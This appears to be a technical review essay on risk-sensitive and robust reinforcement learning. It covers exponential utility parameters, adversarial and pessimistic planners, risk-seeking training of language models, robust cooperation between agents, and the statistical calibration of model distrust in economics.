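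An example with one tile shows how long the persistence lasts. The tile pushes the robot either to the goal (worth 1) or into a hole (worth −1), and the robot starts with a uniform belief about the odds. It can also take another route worth 0. If every push sends it into the hole, the robot stops using the tile after one push at β = 0.2, after two at β = 5 and after eight at β = 20.

A pessimistic robot, by contrast, may avoid a safe tile indefinitely, because it collects no data about a tile it avoids. Even if it gets data without visiting the tile, its estimate of the tile's value changes slowly when β is extreme. At β = −400, the value is −0.98 with no data, −0.19 after a thousand pushes split evenly, and −0.02 after ten thousand. At β = −∞, it stays at −1, because no finite number of pushes can rule out terrible odds.

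### Two-player soft Q-learning

The environment in these experiments was a set of tiles. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, replaced it with a second player whose actions the learner can observe. They wanted computer opponents that people would enjoy playing, which means opponents of adjustable strength. The learner keeps a table of Q(s, x, y), as Littman's does, and after each move shifts the relevant entry towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. That value is

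V(s) = (1/α) log Σ q_A(x) exp(αQ_A(s, x)), with Q_A(s, x) = (1/β) log Σ q_E(y) exp(βQ(s, x, y)),

where the default policies q_A and q_E are both uniform, so an opponent with β near zero plays at random.

The first test of the method used a grid of 5 by 6 cells. The player earned 1 for picking up an object and lost 0.02 for each move, and the two players could block each other. A perfect adversary can always keep the player from the object. With α = 20 and β ranging from −20 to 20, the player earned little with strong adversaries and a lot with weak adversaries or helpers. Lowering α to 5 reduced the player's reward slightly.

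The same pattern held in the video game Pong, where a neural network replaced the table and each point was worth 1 to the scorer and −1 to the other side. A player with α = 20 lost on average to an opponent with β = −50 and did well when the opponent was weak or cooperative. A player could also even out a match by keeping its α close to a running estimate of |β|. With α = 50, a player was much stronger than an opponent with β = −20, but with this adjustment its average reward fell to about 0.

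### Who moves first

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar also present a proof that the game has a single value, whichever player's side it is computed from. A matching game tests this claim. The player and the opponent each pick left or right, and the player gets 1 if the picks match and 0 if they don't. Both become fully rational as α goes to infinity and β to minus infinity. From the player's side, the formula for V then becomes the max over the player's choice x of the min over the opponent's choice y, which is 0, because the opponent can always pick the other side. From the opponent's side, with the roles exchanged, it becomes the min over y of the max over x, which is 1. If both choose at the same time, each does best to flip a coin, and the game is worth 1/2. Littman's rule for a foe also gives 1/2, so the closed formula does not reproduce that rule in the limit.

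The discrepancy is nearly as large at the settings of the grid experiment, α = 20 and β = −20, where the formula gives 0.035 from the player's side and 0.965 from the opponent's. The two values also differ when the opponent is cooperative, unless α = β. At α = 20 and β = 5, they are 0.863 from the player's side and 0.965 from the opponent's.

The proof and the formula describe different games. In the proof, each player commits to one distribution over actions without seeing what the other does, in which case the order of max and min doesn't matter. To derive the formula, however, Grau-Moya and colleagues solve for the opponent's best response separately for every action x, which assumes that the opponent sees the player's action before moving. The version computed from the opponent's side assumes instead that the player sees the opponent's action before moving. Each side therefore plans as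 if it moves first, and the two plans can't both be right about the same game.

The assumed order of moves affects behaviour but not convergence, since each version of the formula shrinks errors by a factor of γ. A player that values the matching game at 0.035 would rather take a sure 0.1 elsewhere, although simultaneous play would earn it 0.5. In Pong, a paddle moves only slightly between decisions, so the order of moves within a step probably matters little. Guessing the other player's move matters more in the grid, where players block each other by heading for the same cell. The formula's order suits a chance tile, a gust of wind or an error in the model, because the environment then acts after the robot does. The planner with beliefs about θ therefore doesn't have this problem.

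### A fresh worst case at every step

Both the robust equation and the planner with β let the environment choose its distortion separately in each state. This condition is called rectangularity because the set of possible models is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann list the properties it preserves: some best policy depends only on the current state, the values satisfy a robust version of the usual recursion, and a computer can find the policy in polynomial time.

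A rectangular planner chooses the worst case separately at each step, so the combined worst case may be impossible. Suppose a robot must cross two tiles on a floor that slopes slightly in an unknown direction, either left or right. The first tile has a hole on its left and the second has a hole on its right. The robot falls into a tile's hole with probability 0.3 if the floor slopes toward the hole and 0.1 if it slopes away. Under either slope, the robot gets across with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so if success is worth 1 and a fall −1, the crossing is worth 0.26. A rectangular planner assumes that the floor slopes left at the first tile and right at the second. It computes a success probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and values the crossing at −0.02, so it would choose a detour worth 0.1 instead. An optimistic rectangular planner assumes the reverse slopes and values the crossing at 0.62.

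Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) note that planning against separate worst cases can be highly conservative, while planning against general ambiguity sets is intractable. As a compromise, they propose modeling the transition probabilities as a linear function of uncertain factors, so one factor can affect many states together, as the slope does.

Penalizing the opponent for each nat of KL divergence does not remove the problem. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Without discounting, an opponent penalized for distorting the whole run therefore does just as well by choosing its distortion one step at a time, and it can tilt one tile to the left and the next to the right. The planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues goes further, since its objective draws θ afresh from the distorted belief at every visit, even to the same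 tile. It also keeps separate counts for each state and action, so a push on the first tile does not change its belief about the second, although both depend on the slope.

The rectangular condition also determines whether the environment can respond to the robot's action. If the environment chooses a separate distortion for every action, it can respond, and the robot gains nothing by randomising. If it must choose one distortion per state, covering all actions together, it commits before the robot acts, and randomising can help, as in the matching game. Ho and colleagues' definition, which separates the errors only by state, allows this weaker condition.

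### One exponential or many

A designer can apply the exponential once, to the total reward of a run, or at each step, to the value of what comes next. Without discounting, the two methods give the same answer because the average of exp(β × total) equals exp(β × first reward) times the average of exp(β × the rest), with the same β throughout. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) traces the resulting recursion to Howard and Matheson in 1972. It notes two benefits: the best policy can be deterministic, and it remains the best policy for every later part of the problem. Most other measures of risk lack the second property.

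Discounting breaks the equivalence. Let r be the first reward and L the discounted total from the next step onwards. Then

(1/β) log E[exp(β(r + γL))] = r + γ × (1/(βγ)) log E[exp(βγL)].

The right-hand side is γ times a certainty equivalent of L, but with attitude parameter βγ instead of β. One step later the parameter is βγ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent that applies the exponential to the discounted total plans to be only a tenth as pessimistic in 22 steps as it is now.

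Such an agent can change its mind for no reason. In the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and a 0.6 chance of 1, the agent gambles if β is above −0.81. An agent with β = −2 that will face this choice in ten steps evaluates it today with β = −2 × 0.9¹⁰ = −0.70. The gamble is then worth 0.514, so the agent plans to take it. If it recalculates when it arrives, it uses β = −2, values the gamble at 0.366 and refuses. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves that criteria of this exponential form are consistent over time when the parameter stays constant.

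The cause is that β depends on the units of utility, as it does in a single choice. Discounting rescales utility at every step, and the exponential criterion lacks positive homogeneity, so doubling every payoff does not always double the value. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes this. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) finds that dynamic programming does not need positive homogeneity when future reward is undiscounted.

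Applying the exponential at each step, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' planner does, avoids the reversal because the same β applies at every step. An agent with β = −2 then refuses the gamble when it arrives, as it planned to ten steps earlier. The drawback is that the result is no longer the certainty equivalent of a simple quantity such as the total reward.

The two versions are easy to confuse in an algorithm. Noorani and colleagues start from the discounted total and derive a recursion for its average exponential,

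W(s) = max over a of exp(βr(s, a)) × E[W(s′)^γ].

The paper shows that the recursion is exact only when γ = 1. Otherwise it replaces the average of a power with the power of an average, so the paper recommends it for γ near 1. For negative β, the max in the recursion must become a min, because a smaller average exponential is then better. With that change, substituting W = exp(βF) gives F(s) = max over a of r + (1/β) log E[exp(βγF(s′))], which is a step-by-step criterion. The recursion solves this criterion exactly, even when it only approximates the original objective.

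When |β| is large, long horizons make learning harder, even without discounting. In *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fei and Xu (2024) study games of H steps in which each player has its own β and receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step. They measure regret, the reward players lose while learning. They prove that in some games no algorithm can keep total regret below a bound proportional to (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H), where β is the value for the most risk-sensitive player. For ten steps, this factor is 1.7 at |β| = 0.1 and about 2,200 at |β| = 1, regardless of the sign of β.

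A single regret bound for all players can also hide bad play. In Fei and Xu's example, an algorithm looks almost optimal even though it always chooses the worst action for every player except the most sensitive one, because the bound allows large losses. Fei and Xu therefore divide each player's regret by that player's own factor before comparing players.

### Risk-seeking training for language models

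Since 2025, researchers have used a positive β to make language models explore. A model learns by producing several answers to a question, receiving a reward for each and becoming more likely to produce the better ones. Training on average reward tends to concentrate the model on a few solutions it already favours. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, maximise the certainty equivalent of the reward instead. The randomness now comes from the model's own sampling, so β no longer describes an environment. In practice only the weight that each answer gets in the update changes. It becomes

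(1/β) × (exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) − 1),

which tends to r minus the average reward as β goes to zero.

With right-or-wrong rewards, this shifts training towards hard questions. Under average-reward training, a question the model gets right once in 16 attempts has the same total weight in the update as one it gets wrong once in 16. At β = 2, the hard question has five times the weight of the easy one.

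Jiang and colleagues first show the effect on a bandit with 100 arms. The best arm has a reward of 1, but the policy starts out concentrated around a lower peak with a reward of 0.6. Policies with β below 4 stayed there, and those with β of 4 or more found the best arm. When nearly every sample has a reward of 0.6, a sample with a reward of 1 has a weight of 0.4 at β = 0, 0.99 at β = 4 and 2.9 at β = 8. Learning slows down for very large β, because the ratio inside the bracket can't exceed one over the probability of the best arm, while the factor 1/β keeps shrinking.

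They then trained five open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on one of three datasets, β = 2 raised the average share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent, and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only on the second measure, from 37.5 to 42.0 per cent. Results on some easy problems became less reliable, as 3 per cent of problems that the ordinary method always solved now failed occasionally, while 1 per cent went from failing occasionally to always being solved. Two of the five models still did worse than their untrained versions when allowed very many attempts, so a positive β reduced the narrowing but did not always prevent it.

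Optimism suits a search for one record-breaking solution even better, because failed attempts cost only computing time. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keep training a model on the very problem it is trying to solve, and at the end they keep only its best answer. On a contest to write fast code for a graphics chip, they compared several versions of their method:

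| Training objective | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best running time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β adjusted during training | yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β fixed at 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, β adjusted during training | no | 5,274 |

The best human entry took 1,371 µs. A fixed β was hard to set because a large value made early training unstable, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. Starting from earlier solutions mattered more than the objective. Without those solutions, even the exponential objective did hardly better than sampling from an untrained model, at 5,352 µs. The comparison uses the best result of each run on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

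*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses this objective to train a guidance model that proposes changes, which a second model with frozen weights carries out. *CURIO* (2026) warns that a larger β may reduce exploration of directions that look poor now but would lead to better results later. A high β rewards only surprises that have already turned out well, so *CURIO* adds a separate bonus to the objective for steps whose consequences a learned model predicts badly.

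## What the imagined opponent is allowed to change

A pessimistic planner is robust only to the kinds of change its imagined opponent can make. In the planner of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the opponent can worsen the odds on a chance tile, but it can't reduce the goal's reward or put a second robot in the way. A designer who calls an agent robust therefore has to say whether it is robust to changes in the rewards, the transition probabilities or the behaviour of other agents.

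### An opponent who changes the rewards

Rewards are often estimates. A system that learns what people want by watching their choices, for example, has only an approximate reward to maximise. Some protection against errors in it comes from a term already in the objective, the agent's penalty of 1/α per nat for departing from its default policy. Ortega and Lee prove that an agent with this penalty acts as if an adversary could subtract a cost C(x) from the utility of each action x. With q as the default policy, the problem

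maximise over p: Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/α) D(p ‖ q)

has the same solution as

maximise over p the minimum over C of: Σ p(x) [U(x) − C(x)] + (1/α) [Σ q(x) exp(αC(x)) − 1].

The last term is the price that the adversary pays, which rises exponentially with the costs it imposes. To check the equivalence, hold p fixed and set the derivative with respect to C(x) to zero. The adversary's best choice is then

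C(x) = (1/α) log [p(x) / q(x)].

At this choice, the price is zero because p and q both sum to 1. The average cost is D(p ‖ q)/α, which equals the agent's penalty. The adversary lowers the payoffs of actions that the agent has become more likely to take and raises the payoffs of the others. When the agent responds optimally, every action has the same net payoff U − C.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to problems with many steps and to a family of divergences that includes KL. It also converts the adversary's penalty into a limit, which for KL is Σ q(x) exp(αC(x)) ≤ 1 in every state. If a change in the rewards stays within this limit, the policy earns at least its value under the penalised objective. This follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which bounds the average cost by Σ p(x) C(x) ≤ (1/α) [D(p ‖ q)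 + log Σ q(x) exp(αC(x))], because the limit makes the logarithm zero or negative.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the limit with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 and a default policy that picks each half the time. The formulas give these results:

| α | Probability of the better action | Worst-case change to its reward | Worst-case change to the other reward | Guaranteed average | Guarantee for an agent that always takes the better action |
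|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | −0.149 | +0.151 | 0.951 | −5.83 |
| 1 | 0.574 | −0.139 | +0.161 | 0.961 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 0.953 | −0.064 | +0.236 | 1.036 | 1.031 |

A small agent parameter α corresponds to a strong adversary, so a smaller α also means that the agent distrusts its rewards more. This is true for either sign of β, so an agent can expect help from its environment and still hedge against a mistaken reward.

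The limit excludes many ordinary errors. The adversary can't lower one reward and leave the others alone, or lower all of them together, because the sum would then exceed 1. It also can't lower the reward for x by more than (1/α) log(1/q(x)), which is 0.069 at α = 10 in the example. Brekelmans and colleagues show this trade-off in a grid world where a pill is worth 5 and stepping in water gives a reward of −1. On the tile next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping onto the pill and raises the rewards for moving towards the water.

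A policy alone does not determine which changes it withstands. An agent that picks the better of two actions 95.3% of the time could have α = 10 and rewards that differ by 0.3, or α = 1 and rewards that differ by 3. The largest reward cut the limit allows is ten times greater in the second case.

### Random actions and wrong dynamics

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for randomising, equal to 1/α times the entropy of its policy. With n actions, the entropy is log n minus the KL divergence from a uniform default, so the bonus and the KL penalty lead to the same policy. Eysenbach and Levine argued in 2021 that this method is provably robust to some disturbances.

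Brekelmans and colleagues found that the constant log n causes problems when working out which disturbances these are. In the example with α = 10, the adversary's worst choice under the entropy bonus is to raise both rewards to 1.105. The guaranteed average is then also 1.105, more than the agent could earn from the true rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The true rewards also violate the limit, which would mean the policy isn't robust to the rewards it was trained on. Eysenbach and Levine's version of the limit also led them to argue that a larger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust. Replacing the entropy bonus with the divergence from a uniform policy lowers the guarantee by (log n)/α and removes both oddities in the example, without changing the agent's behaviour.

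Random actions don't generally protect an agent from errors in its model of the dynamics. Take the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with a nominal chance of 0.6. An agent with α = 10 and β near zero gambles 73 per cent of the time, and its guaranteed average is 0.562. If the true chance of winning is 0.2, it earns only 0.281. The guarantee doesn't cover this error for any α, because the error lowers the value of the gamble without raising the value of the safe option. An agent with β = −1 and a very large α always takes the safe option and earns 0.5.

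That second agent is exposed to errors in the rewards instead. If the safe option's reward turns out to be 0.2 and the gamble is as good as the model predicts, the agent gets 0.2. With β = −1 and α = 10, it would have split its choices almost evenly and got 0.377. A designer who wants to protect against both kinds of error needs both parameters. Brekelmans and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Derman, Geist and Mannor that also uses two penalties, one on the policy to protect against changed rewards and one on the value function to protect against changed dynamics.

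### Training against a second learner

For a complicated robot, no one can write down the transition probabilities and tilt them. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues proposed training two learners instead. The protagonist controls the robot, while the adversary pushes on it and receives the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. The designer limits the adversary by choosing which forces it can apply and how strong they can be, rather than by imposing a penalty per nat. In 2019 Pan and colleagues added an explicit measure of risk, the disagreement among several estimates of an action's value, and trained the protagonist to avoid risky actions.

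Both learners change at once, so training is often unstable. Later researchers found that it can fail to converge even for linear systems with quadratic costs. Several groups therefore start with a weak adversary and strengthen it on a schedule, which is like moving β gradually away from zero.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the adversary's strength depend on the robot's state. They define a risk score R(s) that rises when, for example, a walking robot's torso drops below a threshold height. The adversary's reward is −(r + R(s)), where r is the protagonist's reward, so the adversary loses reward by pushing a robot that is already about to fall. They compared three versions on a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. Weakening the attacks in high-risk states gave higher and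 steadier returns than ignoring the risk, while strengthening them destabilised training and lowered the final performance.

This is because a learner needs informative experience. An unrestrained adversary keeps the walker on the ground, where its actions make little difference and it learns little about running. A planner that computes its worst case from a model doesn't have this problem. With a fixed β, such a planner distorts its model most where the stakes are highest, which is often where the robot is in danger, so the best opponent for planning may be a poor one for learning.

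The full method also trains the protagonist's two value estimates to agree more closely. The underlying algorithm always uses the lower of the two, so when an adversary drives them apart the protagonist undervalues its options. For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it:

| Task | 2017 method | Best scheduled method | Wu and colleagues |
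|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Pole, balancing | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over five training runs. The new method has the highest mean on every task, but the evidence that it is better is weak. Its lead over the 2017 method on the walker is about 1.4 standard errors, the hopper results vary enormously, and the pole task is too easy to separate the methods. The comparison of attack strengths is more informative than the final scores because it changes only how the adversary behaves in risky states.

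### Teammates who might stop helping

The opponent can also change what other agents do. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common problem, which is that agents that learn to cooperate with one partner often do badly with another. In its games, all players receive the same shared reward, and each incurs a private penalty for its own effort. The nominal model is the partner's actual strategy, and the agent plans for the worst deviation from it, with deviations penalized at the usual rate of 1/|β| per nat. The agent also receives an entropy bonus with weight 1/α.

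Their simplest example shows why this pessimism can make agents cooperate more. Two players each choose whether to work. If at least one works, both receive 1, but working reduces a player's own payoff by 0.4. With α = 5 and β near zero, the game has three equilibria. In one, each player works 56 per cent of the time. In the other two, one player free-rides, working only 20 per cent of the time while the other works 88 per cent.

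The worst thing a partner can do is stop working. The hard worker would lose little, because it usually secures the reward by itself, but the free rider would lose almost everything, so pessimism makes it work more. At β = −0.5, the hard worker works 84 per cent of the time and the free rider 28 per cent. Once β is below about −0.83, the free-riding equilibria no longer exist, and both players work at least 60 per cent of the time.

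Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this kind, enough pessimism rules out any given amount of free-riding. But the theorem's bound is very loose. In this example, it requires a β below −246 to exclude a gap of 0.1 between the two players' expected costs.

Pessimism can even raise the players' average payoff. Suppose two robots push an object towards a target at distance d. Both lose half the squared distance by which their combined force misses d, and each also pays half the square of its own force. Without pessimism, each robot supplies a force of d/3, because it ignores the benefit of its effort to the other robot. The best force for the pair is 0.4d. A pessimistic robot fears that its partner will push less, so it pushes harder, and the equilibrium force is

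d / (3 − |β|/(2α)).

At |β| = α, this is exactly 0.4d, and each robot's loss falls from 0.111d² to 0.100d². These losses exclude the part due to random actions, which β doesn't change. Beyond |β| = 1.71α, the robots work so hard that they are worse off than without pessimism, and at |β| = 2α the criterion breaks down. The formula depends on α because the opponent can exploit only the partner's randomness. If the partner's force were certain, any deviation from it would carry an infinite penalty, and β would have no effect.

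Qu and colleagues call such results a "free lunch" because robustness normally lowers average performance. Here it improves performance because two errors cancel. The robots push too little because they are selfish, and needlessly guarding against an imagined opponent makes them push more.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

To train larger systems, Qu and colleagues give each agent an adversary that plays the partner's role. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalised for straying from the real partner's current policy, which is still changing. The baseline is independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps while playing with its real partner. Both methods trained on the same number of interactions with each game. Afterwards, they paired agents that had trained in separate runs and never played together.

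In the first game, two cooks on a 5-by-5 grid carry onions to a pot. They share 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, and each cook loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. Qu and colleagues trained 30 pairs with each method, using α = 10 and, for the pessimistic agents, β = −10. The baseline always produced a pair in which one cook stood still while the other did the work. When two idle cooks from different pairs played together, they achieved very little. The pessimistic cooks both worked, scored higher with their own partners than the baseline pairs did, and did about as well with cooks from other pairs.

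In the second game, two chasers try to catch a runner. The pessimistic agents did slightly worse than the baseline with their training partners, but much better with an unfamiliar chaser or runner. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own, the pessimistic agents' performance also dropped less when they changed partners. Earlier work had improved play between strangers in Hanabi by raising the entropy bonus, which makes agents act more randomly, but when Qu and colleagues tried this in the cooking and chasing games, it didn't produce reliable cooperation.

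In the last experiment, two language models answered school mathematics problems, read each other's reasoning, and revised their answers over three rounds. Qu and colleagues trained four Qwen models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and then paired models of different sizes. They counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were right.

| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Baseline | β = −10 |
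|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9% | 73.2% |

Pessimism helped every pair, although only one gain exceeds 5 percentage points and the figures have no error bars. The trained models also did better when paired with a weak partner, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and no training for the task. With this partner, the 3-billion-parameter model's own accuracy rose from 55.2 to 63.2 per cent, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 90.1 to 91.7. Accuracy before the debate was similar under both training methods, so Qu and colleagues conclude that the models had improved at working together rather than at mathematics.

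Free-riding may not explain these gains. The 0.5-billion model was right 40.5 per cent of the time when paired with Llama but at least 87.3 per cent of the time when paired with the 4-billion model, so it must have adopted many of its stronger partner's answers. A small model can therefore raise joint accuracy by recognising when to follow its partner, which is a different skill from contributing a fair share of the work.

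### When fear of a partner does harm

Pessimism encourages effort in the working game because one player's effort can replace the other's. It discourages effort when effort helps only if both players make it. In the stag hunt, for example, the payoffs are 4 each for a shared stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for a hare. A hunter who thinks the partner will choose the stag with probability y values the stag at 2, the same as a hare, when β = ½ log((1 − y)/y). For y = 0.9 this is −1.1, so a hunter with a lower β chooses the hare even though it thinks its partner is 90 per cent likely to choose the stag.

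*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a version of the game with the same payoffs, played on a 9-by-9 grid. Mildly pessimistic pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of about 60. Strongly pessimistic pairs settled for hare and earned about 20. When partners were forced to take a fixed action at random moments, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. The hare hunters may still have earned less, since even half of 60 is more than 20.

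In a kitchen game where the cooks had to divide a longer chain of tasks, pessimism lowered returns only slightly. With partners that malfunctioned 30 per cent of the time, moderately pessimistic agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40 per cent. Agents that randomised but weren't pessimistic did no better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to play a Nash equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues also report that, when paired with these Nash agents, moderately pessimistic agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. That comparison is harder to interpret, because an agent can earn more than its teammate without the team doing well.

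### Separate attitudes to the world and to other players

A robot may trust its map of the floor and distrust the other robot on it. Gonzales and colleagues therefore define an equilibrium in which each player has one attitude to the environment and another to the other players. They argue that these risks differ in kind, because the environment's randomness follows fixed rules while other players' strategies change as they learn. Their definition allows many measures of risk. With the exponential one, a player with attitudes β₁ to the environment and β₂ to the others computes

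1. Q(s, x, y) = r(s, x, y) + (1/β₁) log Σ T(s′ | s, x, y) exp(β₁V(s′)), summed over next states s′;
2. V(s) = (1/β₂) log Σ p_E(y) exp(β₂ Σ p_A(x) Q(s, x, y)) + (1/α) × entropy of p_A, with the outer sum over the other players' actions y and the inner sum over the player's own actions x.

In equilibrium, every player's p_A maximises V in every state, given the others' strategies. Step 2 averages over the player's own actions before applying the exponential, so the imagined opponent reacts to the player's strategy and not to the action drawn from it. Randomising can therefore protect the player, unlike in the two-player soft Q-learning formula.

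*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training language models on human preferences. It builds on a method that treats training as a game between two models, in which each model's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other's. An average payoff can hide large differences between rivals. An answer that wins 60 per cent of comparisons against every rival has the same mean as one that wins 90 per cent against half of them and 30 per cent against the rest. At β = −2, the first is still worth 0.60, but the second only 0.515.

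Horwitz and colleagues distinguish four sources of risk: the prompt, the sampling of answers during training, the group of people who judge, and the opposing model. Aversion to risk from the judges or the opposing model changes the equilibrium, while aversion to risk from the prompt or the sampling affects only how training reaches the equilibrium for each prompt. A designer who wants a model that no group of judges strongly dislikes therefore has to apply the pessimism to the judges rather than the prompts.

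## How the parameter is chosen or learned

The designer has to choose β if it represents distrust of a model, and can use the amount of data behind the model as a guide. If β describes how a real environment reacts, the agent can try to measure it.

### Choosing β from the amount of data

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the exponential objective to describe households and policymakers who doubt their own forecasts. Like Grau-Moya and colleagues' planner, their version applies the exponential at every step, so that discounting doesn't change the attitude over time. To use it, they needed a way to decide how large a doubt is reasonable. In 2009 they and Francisco Barillas proposed a statistical answer, which QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* sets out. It has four steps:

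1. Pick a trial β and compute the tilted distribution, which is the model the agent fears.
2. Imagine as many observations as the designer really has, and a test that picks whichever of the two models makes them more probable.
3. Compute how often the test errs when the nominal model is true and how often it errs when the feared model is true. The average of the two is the detection-error probability, p.
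4. Adjust β until p reaches a chosen level, such as 10 per cent.

At β = 0 the models coincide and p is 50 per cent. As β moves away from zero, the feared model becomes easier to rule out, and p falls.

In the earlier choice between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 with a nominal chance of 0.6, the designer might have a record of 20 plays. The log-likelihood ratio of the tilted model to the nominal model is β × (number of plays) × (average payoff − F), where F is the certainty equivalent. With a negative β, the test therefore picks the feared model exactly when the recorded average payoff is below F.

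| β | Feared chance of winning | Test picks the feared model at | Error if nominal model is true | Error if feared model is true | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.476 | 10 wins or fewer | 24.5% | 33.1% | 28.8% |
| −1 | 0.356 | 9 wins or fewer | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| −2 | 0.169 | 7 wins or fewer | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

A designer who wants p to be 10 per cent needs a β of about −1.16, and the agent refuses the gamble. With a record of 100 plays the same 10 per cent gives a β of about −0.52, and the agent accepts. For small β,

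p ≈ Φ(−|β|σ√T / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ the standard deviation of the payoff and T the number of observations. The calibrated β therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and this agent starts to gamble once it has about 40 plays on record.

The formula also shows that β scales with 1/σ. If the designer records payoffs in cents, or the prize grows tenfold, the calibrated β shrinks by the same factor, so the choice of units no longer matters and higher stakes no longer imply a worse model. But a designer who recalibrates β for every option is in effect giving the opponent a fixed budget, about 3.3/T nats at p = 10 per cent, instead of a fixed penalty rate. An agent that uses that budget directly to value the gamble is more cautious, because its valuation doesn't include the opponent's penalty, and it refuses the gamble until it has recorded about 160 plays.

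The designer still has to choose p, and also the sign of β, since an optimistic model can be just as hard to rule out as a pessimistic one. The advantage of the procedure is that p is easier to discuss than β. Few designers have an opinion on whether β should be −0.5 or −2, but many could say whether they would worry about a model that they could rule out with their data 98 times in 100.

### A small doubt with large effects

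QuantEcon applies the method to 235 quarters of American consumption. In the nominal model, consumption grows by an average of 0.495 per cent a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and shocks are permanent. The consumer's utility is the logarithm of consumption. The feared model has the same standard deviation but a lower mean. At p = 10 per cent, the difference is 0.167 standard deviations, so growth averages 0.411 per cent a quarter. The two models are hard to tell apart in any one quarter, but after 60 years consumption is 18 per cent lower under the feared model. By the lecture's calculation, removing ordinary fluctuations in consumption would be worth 0.25 per cent of consumption to this consumer, and removing doubt about the model 8.7 per cent.

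In the first model, β = −0.167 gives p = 10 per cent. In a second model, where consumption returns slowly to a trend after each shock, the same p requires β = −0.83. A shock that fades does less harm, so the opponent gains less from it and needs a lower penalty to make the same change. Using β = −0.167 in the second model would therefore unintentionally reduce the consumer's distrust.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent wanted to explain why American shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. If the consumer trusts the model, this requires a risk aversion coefficient of about 50. The economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found values like that in people's portfolios or insurance choices. If the same behaviour instead reflects distrust of the model, it corresponds to a p of about 3 per cent. That is easier to believe than a risk aversion of 50, but the doubt is still considerable,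 because the consumer worries about a model that could be distinguished from their own 97 times in 100 using nearly 60 years of data.

The calibration can also cover more than one kind of uncertainty. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses detection calculations for a decision maker who is unsure both how the state changes and which hidden state the world is in.

### Why observed choices may not reveal β

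Could an observer work out an agent's β by watching what it does? Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini found in 1999 that even perfect data on a consumer's spending and saving may not be enough. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* reconstructs their argument. The consumer has an uncertain income and saves to smooth spending, and utility falls with the square of the distance between spending and a level at which the consumer would want nothing more. A consumer who trusts the model saves until

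marginal utility today = γR × expected marginal utility next quarter,

where γ is the discount factor and R is one plus the interest rate. A distrustful consumer follows the same rule but takes the expectation under the tilted distribution, in which income is lower and money is needed more. Because this problem is linear-quadratic, the tilted expectation is a constant multiple ζ of the nominal one. The distrustful consumer therefore behaves exactly like a trusting one with a discount factor of γζ.

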